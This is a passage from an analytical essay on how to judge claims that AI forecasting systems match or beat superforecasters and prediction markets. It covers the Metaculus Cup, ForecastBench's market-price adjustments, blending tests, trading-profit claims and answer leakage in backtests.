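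Good Judgment's best example has the same feature. It describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system only matched the market. It adds that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Yet in the same article, Good Judgment gives the European Central Bank's interest rates as a typical subject for dataset questions.

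The test has the advantage of comparing AI, market and superforecasters on the same events. Its weakness is a small sample, because the Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year. In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% before moving closer to the others. The cut happened, so the superforecasters had a squared error of zero, compared with 0.0064 for a forecast of 92% and 0.0144 for one of 88%. They gained very little on that question, and would have had the worst possible score if the Federal Reserve had not cut rates.

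Two further pieces of evidence in *Not So Fast* are weak. The company says language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no scores and admits the sample is small. It also quotes Metaculus's statement that the Pros had won every season "by a large margin", which Metaculus wrote before it had the 2026 results. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 2 September, gives the spring score as −1.25.

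### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the most often cited direct contest between humans and AI. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal.

People took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten concluded that humans and AI were in a "statistical dead heat". The bots looked stronger still partway through the summer cup, holding five of the top ten places on 20 August.

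| Place on 20 August 2026 | Entrant | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | Person | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Person | 588 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533 |

These standings are interim because the autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Alexander claims in his November essay that AI equals or beats top human performance, but his source for the cup is an Economist report of 16 September, which makes the smaller claim that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters.

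A place on such a leaderboard is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, partly because a single question can change the ranking. The bot in first place led the person in second by 40 points, a lead that one question could have produced. On Metaculus's usual scale, a forecaster who gives 90% to the outcome that occurs scores about 40 points more than one who gives it 60%.

In FutureEval's spring figures, the best Pro's average score was uncertain by more than 6 points in either direction after 99 questions. With 50 questions, the uncertainty would grow to about 9 points. The gap between first and tenth place was only 5 points, so the same people and bots could easily have finished in a very different order on a second set of 50 questions.

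A high rank may also reflect persistence as much as accuracy, as in the summer 2025 cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions.

Nobody controls when the entrants forecast or what they have read. A bot can check for news around the clock, while a person with a job may look once a week. On many of its public questions, Metaculus reveals the crowd's forecast after a time, and anyone can then move their own forecast towards it. The human entrants are volunteers competing for a small prize fund ($5,000 in autumn 2026), whereas Metaculus pays its Pros. A person who finishes below a bot may have been less skilled or spent less time.

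The number of bots also matters, because companies can enter several, as Preseen did in FutureEval's spring season, and commentators naturally mention whichever finishes highest. De Neufville calls the cup results "exhibition results" and does not conclude from them that AI has matched human forecasters. His caution is somewhat more credible because he works with Preseen and had reason to make more of its third place.

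He also offers an explanation for the bots' progress. A year earlier he had doubted that language models were the right tool, because they did not seem good at producing new insights. He dropped that doubt once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics. He still thinks their judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now believes that human forecasters often use judgement in place of research they have no time to do. He writes that a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian electoral board documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A model may still be too confident, or fail to open a web page that a person could read.

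### Same questions, same time, same information, current humans

By the summer of 2026, the best specialised AI systems were close to the best human forecasters in all three contests, but not clearly ahead in any. Luck with one set of questions does not fully explain this agreement, because some of the same systems did well in each contest. Cassi's system had the best AI score on ForecastBench in July, came sixth among 173 bots in FutureEval's spring season and was fourth in the cup on 20 August.

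FutureEval deserves the most weight because it controls for factors that the other two do not. Its result could still be wrong for the forecasters Good Judgment has in mind. Hatch says nobody has run a direct contest on the hard cases, such as geopolitics and strategic risk. FutureEval includes geopolitical questions, but its 99 questions are spread over 17 subject areas, which leaves too few in any one area to compare the teams. Hatch has invited the leading AI companies to compete against superforecasters, but none had accepted when he wrote.

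Even careful side-by-side forecasts can fail to meet one of the conditions for a fair comparison. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by experts and the Metaculus crowd alongside those of three AI companies. The crowd's forecasts date from 11 August, weeks after the AI systems' July forecasts, and expert medians exist for only six of the events. The page includes a warning that coverage and dates differ. Scoring the forecasts against each other as they stand would give the crowd the advantage of several weeks of extra news.

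Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI. To show whether experts still add anything to AI, a test must let them use it. Whether or not the experts use AI, a claim that AI has overtaken them should rest on a contest in which both sides answer the same questions at the same time with the same information, and the experts are forecasting today.

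## The market price as a baseline

A contest that gives both sides the same information needs a rule about market prices. Many public questions have a price that anyone can look up in seconds, and it is usually more accurate than their own estimate. That makes the price a demanding baseline, but also the easiest thing for an AI system to copy.

Prices are accurate partly because traders react to news quickly. Alur and colleagues give the example of a market on whether Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents. Anyone who checked the price after that benefited from Musk's announcement, even if they hadn't read it.

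### When matching the crowd proves nothing

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a problem with comparing a model's forecast to a market price the model may have seen. Since May 2023, people on Manifold have bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and have posted their reasons. A language model may have been trained on those posts or may find them with a search. If its forecast then matches the crowd's, the comparison is circular, because the model may have repeated the crowd's number rather than reasoned as well as the crowd.

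An evaluation becomes fully circular when it treats the market price as the correct answer. Alur and colleagues did this for 1,750 markets that were still open, because nobody yet knew the outcomes. Their system's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with a search tool and 0.091 without one. They took this as a sign that search helps, which is reasonable because they had blocked the largest prediction-market sites. But a system that copied every price would have had a perfect score of zero, and one that forecast better than the traders would have scored worse. Blocking the sites doesn't fully prevent copying, because news articles often quote the odds.

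People can also see the crowd's forecast before making their own, but Paleka and colleagues point out that people, unlike AI systems, have an incentive to do better than the crowd. The researchers propose that benchmarks measure how much a system improves on the crowd. Evaluators can then give every system the market price openly, because a system that copies it will show no improvement.

The simplest measure of improvement is the price's Brier score minus the system's, which is positive when the system is more accurate. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that this subtraction cannot change the order of systems that answered the same questions, because it compares them all with the same price score. In ForecastBench's first round, the most accurate of 130 model set-ups on market questions was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt.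 It scored 0.100, while the price scored 0.069. Ranking by improvement would still have put GPT-4o first, but its score of −0.031 would have shown that its forecasts were less accurate than the price it was given.

### ForecastBench's frozen price

ForecastBench follows part of this advice. Its organisers record the price of each market question when they build a question set, ten days before forecasts are due, and include that price in the prompt. In 2024 the superforecasters also saw this price for all 90 of their market questions. One of them wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right".

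For scoring, the organisers use a newer price, from the day forecasts are due. They subtract its squared error from the entry's on each question and average the differences. The published index for market questions is then

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where C is the average squared error of the due-date price, 0.0769 on 11 August 2026, and d is the entry's average difference from that price. A higher index is better, and an entry that always says 50% gets about 50.

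*The copier line*, posted pseudonymously in August 2026 with public data and code, uses this formula to calculate a pure copier's score. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the frozen price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. Copying the frozen price therefore gives a d of 0.0076 and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93.

| Forecast on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
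| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Frozen price, copied unchanged | 70.93 |
| Due-date price, copied unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. The price improved the score in 29 of 30 rounds. Without it, the models did little better than someone who knows nothing, and even with it they did worse than if they had just repeated the price. Of all 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than the frozen price. An index of 51.5 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235, and an index of 68.1 to about 0.102.

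Evidence from ForecastBench's first round supports this. Alur and colleagues found that the best model overall scored 0.109 on the market questions, while the market price given in its prompt scored 0.097.

### Entries that beat the price

*The copier line* also tests whether each of 527 entries differs from the price by more than chance. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) beat the price.

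The post describes 442 entries as worse than the frozen price they were shown, but the tests compare them with the due-date price, which is ten days newer. An entry that copied the frozen price would trail the due-date price by 0.0076 and could be counted as significantly worse, so the figure of 442 overstates how many entries did worse than the price they were shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters also beat a more accurate price than the post's wording suggests.

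*The copier line* treats the due-date price as unavailable to a copier. That is true of a model that works only from the prompt, but a system with web access can look up the live price on the due date, which would raise its index from 70.93 to 72.26 without any forecasting.

The author argues that the two successful tests can be taken at face value because other people had singled out these entries beforehand. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference group since 2024, but less so for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it was already the highest-ranked AI. The best of several hundred entries is likely to have had some luck, and singling it out after it has ranked highest does not correct for that.

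The superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions in one round, where they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Alur and colleagues found a similar gap on 76 market questions from the same round, where the superforecasters scored 0.074 and the market price scored 0.097, with a p-value of 0.07. Superforecasters probably did improve on the price that July, but the evidence is limited.

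Some systems' forecasts are also very close to the market price. In *The copier line*'s data, one anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompt. Such figures raise suspicion of copying but cannot prove it, because on half of the benchmark's market questions the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with it there.

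### How a less accurate forecaster can improve a price

An AI system can be less accurate than the market and still provide information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%. The market price is always off by 10 points, at either 70% or 90%, and the AI's forecast is always off by 15, at either 65% or 95%. If their errors are independent, the four combinations below are equally likely. The blend puts 70% of the weight on the market and 30% on the AI.

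| Market | AI | Blend | Blend's expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 68.5% | 0.173 |
| 70% | 95% | 77.5% | 0.161 |
| 90% | 65% | 82.5% | 0.161 |
| 90% | 95% | 91.5% | 0.173 |

The market's expected score is 0.170 in every row, and the AI's is 0.183. The blend averages 0.167, which is better than either, because opposite errors cancel, as they do when a crowd's forecasts are averaged.

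Now suppose the AI uses the price as an input and overreacts to it, forecasting 65% whenever the price is 70% and 95% whenever it is 90%. Its score is still 0.183, but only the first and last rows can occur. The blend then scores 0.173, worse than the market alone. Two systems with the same Brier score can therefore differ completely in what they add to a price. The encompassing test from the election studies is designed to detect this difference.

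### Blending the AIA Forecaster with market prices

Alur and colleagues ran such a test in November 2025 on AIA Forecaster, the system they built at Bridgewater. They used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, leaving out short-lived and thinly traded ones. For each market they asked for forecasts as of five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. They then found the mixture of AI forecast and price with the lowest Brier score, and scored the mixture on each question using weights fitted on all the others. They did the same for 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

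| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Blend | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the liquid markets, the AI was less accurate than the price, but the most accurate blend of the two gave the AI a third of the weight. The 95% confidence interval for that weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47, so the AI seems to have added some information. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because five questions about one market share the same outcome. The gain was also small, since the blend improved on the price by only about 0.005, while the price improved on always forecasting 50% by 0.139.

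Leakage is one of two other possible explanations for the gain. In a backtest, a search can return an article published after the forecast date, which makes the system appear to know something the traders didn't. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Even a deliberately harsh adjustment for these leaks changed the system's score on ForecastBench questions by less than 0.001, so leakage probably does not account for the whole gain.

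Alternatively, the blend may only have corrected a bias in the price. Alur and colleagues push their system's forecasts away from 50%, so mixing them in could correct a price that is too close to 50%. Rothschild's correction made the same kind of adjustment to election market prices without any new information. Vaticinus Research reports that recalibrating the price alone improved its Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047 on one set of ForecastBench questions, a larger gain than the blend's. The two gains come from different markets, so recalibration might not have worked as well on Bridgewater's questions. Still, they show that a blend should have to beat a recalibrated price as well as the raw one.

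The market price that the AI beat in the ForecastBench result appears to be the frozen one. A system with a search tool could read ten days of news that traders had not seen when they set that price. Other runs on the same 76 questions fit this explanation. A model given the price but no search tool scored 0.103, worse than the price alone. With search, the system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, so the improvement on the old price came from newer information.

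Alur and colleagues also tested the system on live markets in August 2025, where leakage is impossible. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Have newer models added more?

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, looked for a trend in how much information a model's forecast adds to the market price over 25 ForecastBench rounds from July 2024 to May 2026. It fitted one equation that predicts outcomes from the price alone and a second that also uses the model's forecast. It measured the added information as the average increase, from the first equation to the second, in the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

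Adding any variable to such an equation, even random numbers, makes it fit its own data better. With N questions, a useless forecast appears to add 1/(2N) on average, or 0.01 for 50 questions. Vaticinus Research found that the models ForecastBench runs itself appeared to add 0.0046 per forecast before subtracting this effect and about 0.0012 after, so most of the apparent contribution came from the fitting. Adding 0.0012 is like raising the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 60.07%. Models released in 2026 added no more than those from 2024.

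This is good evidence about models without much help, and it agrees with the scores in *The copier line*, but it is much weaker evidence about the best AI systems, which search the web and combine many runs. Systems from outside teams averaged an advantage of 0.0040, which disappears if one round is left out.

For 23 superforecasters the figure was 0.091, about 75 times the models' figure and equivalent to raising the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 65.7%. That ratio is not a reliable measure of human judgement, because it comes from 56 questions in a single round, and the 95% interval for the gap between people and models on those questions runs from 0.004 to 0.177. The comparison also seems to use the frozen price. The superforecasters could follow the news after the price was frozen, while many of the model runs had no news at all.

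### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times test of July 2026 shows why a draw with the market is hard to interpret. The AI system only matched the market on interest-rate decisions, and according to Good Judgment's summary, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" in its forecast for the April 2026 meeting. Before the September 2025 meeting, it had named two of these trackers as its starting points: Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which calculates probabilities from interest-rate futures prices.

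A system that starts from the price and adjusts it only slightly will score about the same as the price, however good its judgement. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgement to see where the market was wrong. The test covers only about 14 meetings, so it could also have missed a modest improvement on the market.

Superforecasters have a better record on the same subject. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the Financial Times as saying that they had beaten the futures market in 2023, 2024 and the first part of 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites the newspaper's analysis as putting their average advantage at 30% for 2024–2025. According to Good Judgment, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted towards the Federal Reserve ending its rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.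 A system that follows the market could not have done that, though Good Judgment may have chosen the example because it was a success.

Some of the superforecasters' advantage may arise because the comparison treats raw market prices as probabilities. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the market price implied a probability of roughly 92%. The correction that Rothschild applied to election prices would raise that to 98.9%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 100%. The correction was built for elections and may not suit interest rates, but a comparison with the raw price alone cannot show whether the superforecasters had more insight into the Federal Reserve or were just more willing to say 100%.

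The result may also depend on the market. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which Kalshi beat professional forecasters. Superforecasters who beat futures might not beat Kalshi. Kalshi's perfect record of picking outcomes does not show how good its probabilities were, for the same reason that a list of election winners does not.

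### Trading profit as evidence

A system that forecasts better than the market should be able to make money by trading on it. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading for profit as the ideal final test of a forecasting system. Copying the market price earns nothing and loses money after fees. Leaked answers can't help either, because the questions are still open when the trades are made.

The best-known claims appear in Scott Alexander's July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. The founder of the start-up Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed both claims but said the stock-market result could be luck. The figures come from the companies themselves, which both sell or promote AI forecasting.

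Because trading has costs, a lack of profit does not prove a lack of skill. Suppose a contract is priced at 60 cents and a system correctly puts the chance at 63%. If the cheapest seller wants 61 cents and the exchange charges 1.5 cents, the system pays 62.5 cents for a contract worth 63, losing five-sixths of its advantage to costs. A scored test would have counted the same forecast as a clear improvement on the market price.

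High percentage returns are also easier to make from a small stake. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, or doubling it every two weeks. At first the system needed to find only a few dollars' worth of mispriced contracts, and thinly traded markets have plenty of those. Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again, which would mean ending up with some $200 billion. The founder said no, explaining that his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

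Profit in thin markets shows that a system can find neglected questions and act on them quickly. Alexander notes that a person might spend hours finding and researching one opportunity, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. This speed is valuable, but it is different from being more accurate than a price set by many informed people. Two equally accurate systems could earn very different amounts if one checks a hundred times as many markets.

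A trader's final balance also depends on how much risk they took. Someone who stakes everything on even-odds bets needs 16 wins in a row to turn $35 into more than $2 million. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536 with no skill, and about 1 in 3,500 with a 60% chance of winning each bet. Preseen's result is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but it could come from a moderate advantage and large bets, and the final balance alone isn't enough to tell whether it came from that or from a great advantage used carefully. Preseen's strong results in scored forecasting contests, including first place in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, make real skill more plausible.

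FutureSearch's stock-market claim needs a different check. Its portfolio is "market-neutral", meaning it balances bets on rising and falling shares so that its return does not depend on the market as a whole. The natural comparison is the interest on cash, allowing for how much the portfolio's value swings. Suppose luck typically moves its yearly return by 20 percentage points. A fund run without skill would then have about an 11% chance of beating cash by at least 25 points in a given year. Among ten such funds, the chance that at least one did so would be 67%.

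That one fund is also the most likely to talk about its returns. People whose bots lost their first $35 have little reason to tell a journalist, so the published stories overstate how well AI traders do. Paleka and colleagues suggest two remedies from finance: report returns relative to their risk, and test the same strategy over several separate periods. A convincing record would list every trade, including the losing ones, from a date announced in advance, along with the costs and the amount of money available at each price.

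### What to measure against a price

To test a claim that an AI system forecasts better than a market, the evaluator should record the market price at the moment of each forecast, give it to every forecaster, human or AI, and report how much each one improves on it. The evaluator should name the market and also test a corrected price, with the correction fitted on earlier questions. If the system is less accurate than the price, the evaluator should test a blend of the two, with weights chosen beforehand, and credit the system with new information only if the blend beats the corrected price.

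A system meant for questions that have no market also needs to be tested without market prices. ForecastBench's own models score a respectable 68.1 with a price in the prompt but 51.5 without one. The lower score is the better guide for a company asking whether its supplier will go bankrupt, because that question has no market price.

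## Choosing questions and keeping answers from leaking

Whether an AI system beats experts can depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a system has a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.12 on questions that a data series can answer and 0.18 on questions about politics, while a team of experts scores 0.16 and 0.14. The system then has the better overall score only if more than half of the questions can be answered from a data series.

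| Share of data questions | AI system | Experts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.138 | 0.154 | AI system |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.150 | Tie |
| 30% | 0.162 | 0.146 | Experts |

Whoever chooses the questions can decide the result, even by accident. The danger is greater in a backtest because the testers already know the outcomes, which can influence their choice of questions or leak to the forecaster.

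### What different questions reward

| Kind of question | Example | What a good score mostly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly settled | On 28 September 2025: will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September? | Checking the news and being confident |
| Data look-up | Will the Philippines have more riots in a given month than its average over the past year? | Finding the figures and the base rate |
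| Sport | Will the Seattle Seahawks beat the New England Patriots in the first game of the season? | Knowing the teams' records |
| New political event | Will the US government resume collecting student loan payments in 2025? | Judging what people in power will do |

Question pools reflect the interests of the people who use each site. Paleka and colleagues show that sport accounts for 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in one version of ForecastBench's question bank. On Manifold, people ask questions about their own lives, such as "Will I lift weights today?" Evaluators often screen out such questions by requiring a minimum number of forecasters, but this also removes many sensible questions, especially ones that resolve quickly.

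Scores vary widely by subject. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight AI models on 287 questions in nine subject areas. With search tools, the models' average result was equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.14 on health and about 0.26 on culture, the latter slightly worse than always answering 50%. Searching helped most in technology and culture, perhaps because a company's own page often holds the decisive fact. It made the average result slightly worse in geopolitics. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because geopolitical coverage is largely commentary and competing predictions, but with only 15 questions in that area, the drop could be due to chance.

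### ForecastBench's dataset and market questions

ForecastBench generates its dataset questions from templates. One template covers whether a country will have more riots or protests in a given month than its recent average, and another covers whether it will have more than ten times that average. Others cover whether a share price, an interest rate or the temperature at a French weather station will rise, whether a swimmer will still hold a world record, and whether a vaccine for a named disease will exist. The prompt includes the current value of the series. Tenfold jumps in unrest are rare and most swimming records survive a month, so a forecaster can answer many of these questions well from history alone.

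Paleka and colleagues object that 3,353 of the bank's 6,402 questions are about security and defence, nearly all of them about conflict counts. This matters less than it seems, because Karger and colleagues draw the same number of questions from each source and then spread them across subjects. But drawing equally creates a different imbalance, because 52 French weather stations get about as many questions as all of Polymarket.

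The market questions come from four forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute considers them the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, while Good Judgment objects that some are effectively data questions. Another weakness is that many have almost certain answers. One example is the India and Pakistan question in the table above, which concerned a very unlikely event and had two days left to run. Bastani and colleagues give two other examples of very unlikely events from the same round: a human setting foot on Mars by 2030, and the United States reporting 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by the end of 2025.

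Half of the market questions are nearly settled, with prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Forecasters answer these almost identically, which shrinks the differences between their average scores. If an AI system trails experts by 0.03 on the uncertain half of a pool and ties with them on the nearly settled half, its overall gap is 0.015. Needless caution still worsens scores on the nearly settled half, since answering 12% when the true chance is 2% adds 0.01 to the expected score.

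Questions with prices near 50% distort the comparison in another way. Across the 423,396 resolved forecasts in *The copier line*'s data, the average entry did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. Its result relative to the price was 0.035 better there than on nearly settled questions, which is twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

This pattern can appear without any skill. Someone who always says 50% matches the market when the price is 50%. When the price is 2% and correct, their expected score is 0.23 worse than the market's. On a test of only toss-ups, almost any system would score about as well as the market.

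Superforecasters disagreed about how much a win on ForecastBench would mean. Good Judgment reports that some thought the design made an early AI win more likely for reasons largely unrelated to forecasting ability. Another expected the final improvement to be "brutally hard for AI". Some market questions need judgement, but the average mixes them with many that don't. A better test would report separate results for one-off events priced between, say, 10% and 90%. It should compare AI with a group of experts, because even a weak forecaster scores close to the price on such questions.

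### When humans and AIs answer different questions

The superforecasters of July 2024 and the AI systems of 2026 answered different ForecastBench questions, so any comparison of the two groups has to account for how hard each set of questions was.

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed-effects model, which splits each score into two parts:

score = forecaster's part + question's part + random error

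A regression estimates all the parts together, using forecasters who answered questions from more than one set. In the small invented example below, one older AI model answered every question.

| | 2024, question 1 | 2024, question 2 | 2026, question 3 | 2026, question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.15 |
| Older AI model | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
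| New AI system | – | – | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The new system's average is much better than the experts', but the later questions were probably easier, since the older model averaged 0.21 on the 2024 questions and 0.09 on the 2026 ones. The experts beat the older model by 0.06, and the new system beat it by only 0.03. The method estimates that if everyone had answered all four questions, the experts would have averaged 0.09, the new system 0.12 and the older model 0.15, which puts the experts ahead of the new system by 0.03.

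The method assumes that the gap between any two forecasters is the same, on average, in every set of questions. Suppose the older model cannot search for news. By 2026 its knowledge is two years out of date, which adds 0.04 to its score on each of the later questions. With current knowledge it would have scored 0.02 and 0.08, so the new system would be 0.01 worse than the older model instead of 0.03 better. The experts' true lead is then 0.07. The regression attributed the effect of the older model's outdated knowledge to harder questions, which made the new system look better than it was.

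ForecastBench reduces this error by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, but this makes the chain of comparisons longer. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, so they had to estimate its relative performance entirely through models released in between. If such a chain had four links, each with an independent error of about 0.01, the total error would be about 0.02, which equals the gap they reported between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

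The assumption also fails when forecasters have different strengths. In the example that opened this section, the experts lead by 0.04 on politics and trail by 0.04 on data questions. A single number cannot describe both differences, and the number the regression produces will depend on the mix of questions.

For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's error from the forecaster's. This adjustment is neutral only if a forecaster's advantage over the market doesn't change with difficulty. *The copier line* estimates that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.067. Moving an average forecaster to a pool where the market's error is 0.10 higher would therefore improve its adjusted score by 0.033 with no gain in skill.

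Some AI entries have over 3,000 resolved market questions, while the superforecasters have only 57. This difference apparently didn't cause a serious bias. When the post's author reweighted the results to account for the different mix of prices, the superforecasters' lead over the market changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The reweighting adjusted only for price levels, so a difference in subject matter could still affect the comparison.

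Comparing adjusted scores is still much better than comparing raw ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the method a serious attempt at the problem but stresses that it extrapolates and cannot replace a head-to-head contest. The assumption is unnecessary only when forecasters answer the same questions.

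### How answers leak into a backtest

In a backtest, a system forecasts from a past date using only information available then. This gives results immediately, but it is fair only if no later information reaches the system. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* treats backtests as a warning sign because such leaks are extremely hard to eliminate.

A model may already know the answers to some questions that were resolved after its published cutoff date. Developers publish this date to tell users when the model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and they don't guarantee that it has seen nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They note that it could have guessed the date, since newspapers in October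 were already discussing a possible meeting. Later rounds of training can add newer facts, as can the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot.

The strictest remedy for leakage is to use only questions about events after the model's release. But training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates, and new models arrive quickly, so this leaves a short window with few questions, most of them short-term.

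Search engines can also leak answers, because a web page can change while its date stays the same. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages dated before the award. One result, dated January 2024, mentioned the prize. Comments and sidebars on old pages can also contain current news.

A page's search rank can reveal later information even when the page itself hasn't changed. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. The search used today's rankings, which reflect what has happened since. An article that predicted an event correctly may also rank higher once the event has happened. Deleting every page with later information doesn't fully solve the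 problem either, because it removes articles that might have misled a forecaster before they were updated, which makes the test too easy.

Sometimes a question's inclusion in a test reveals its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a tester in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the only answer anyone could know by 2025 was No. Paleka and colleagues estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions Halawi and colleagues used had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another benchmark. Even if a system spotted every one of the 3.8% and would otherwise have scored 0.18 on them, its average would improve by only about 0.007, but that is about a quarter of the gap between Halawi's system and the crowd.

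Questions written from news reports are more likely to leak their answers. One benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on earlier questions from this benchmark and gave it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could not have known about the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions were written.

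### The "superhuman" forecaster of September 2024

The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* introduced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a simple news search. The Center tested it on 177 past events. The bot picked the right outcome 87.7% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The difference is about one question. This measure also does not account for how confident each forecast was.

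Danny Halawi, whose own system had trailed the crowd by 0.03, then ran the group's published code on 324 questions that all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, according to results quoted in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the crowd improved on that by 0.109 and the bot by 0.055, about half as much.

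Halawi also found a likely leak. The group had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, but it had information about Mike Johnson replacing Kevin McCarthy as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened at the end of that month. The Metaculus data included a question on this. Another critic tested Google's date limit with one of the group's examples, a possible Israeli attack on Iran. The first result was dated 2022 but included updates from April 2024. The group did filter out articles that obviously contained later information, so the bot may never have received this one.

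The rerun doesn't prove that leakage caused the original result, because the questions changed too. The crowd's 87% success rate suggests that the first set was fairly easy, and easy questions make it harder for a good forecaster to outperform others. One reader thought the new result was so bad that somebody should check the rerun too. Whatever the cause, the claim to match the crowd should have held on newer questions, and it did not. *AI forecasting in 2026* says that, partly because of such problems, Metaculus does not accept backtests as conclusive evidence that a bot equals top human forecasters.

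### A more careful backtest

Wang and colleagues at Zhejiang University and the company Raven Labs designed their October 2026 backtest to close these routes. All 287 questions use 1 July 2026 as the forecast date.

Many of the questions come from calendars of scheduled announcements, with a threshold set by a fixed rule, so writing them doesn't require knowing the outcome. One is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The other questions, including 33 from Polymarket, concern events that were pending on 1 July.

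The AI models could search an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before 1 July, and 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date. The archive ranks pages by matching words, using statistics from before the cutoff, so later events cannot affect the order of the results.

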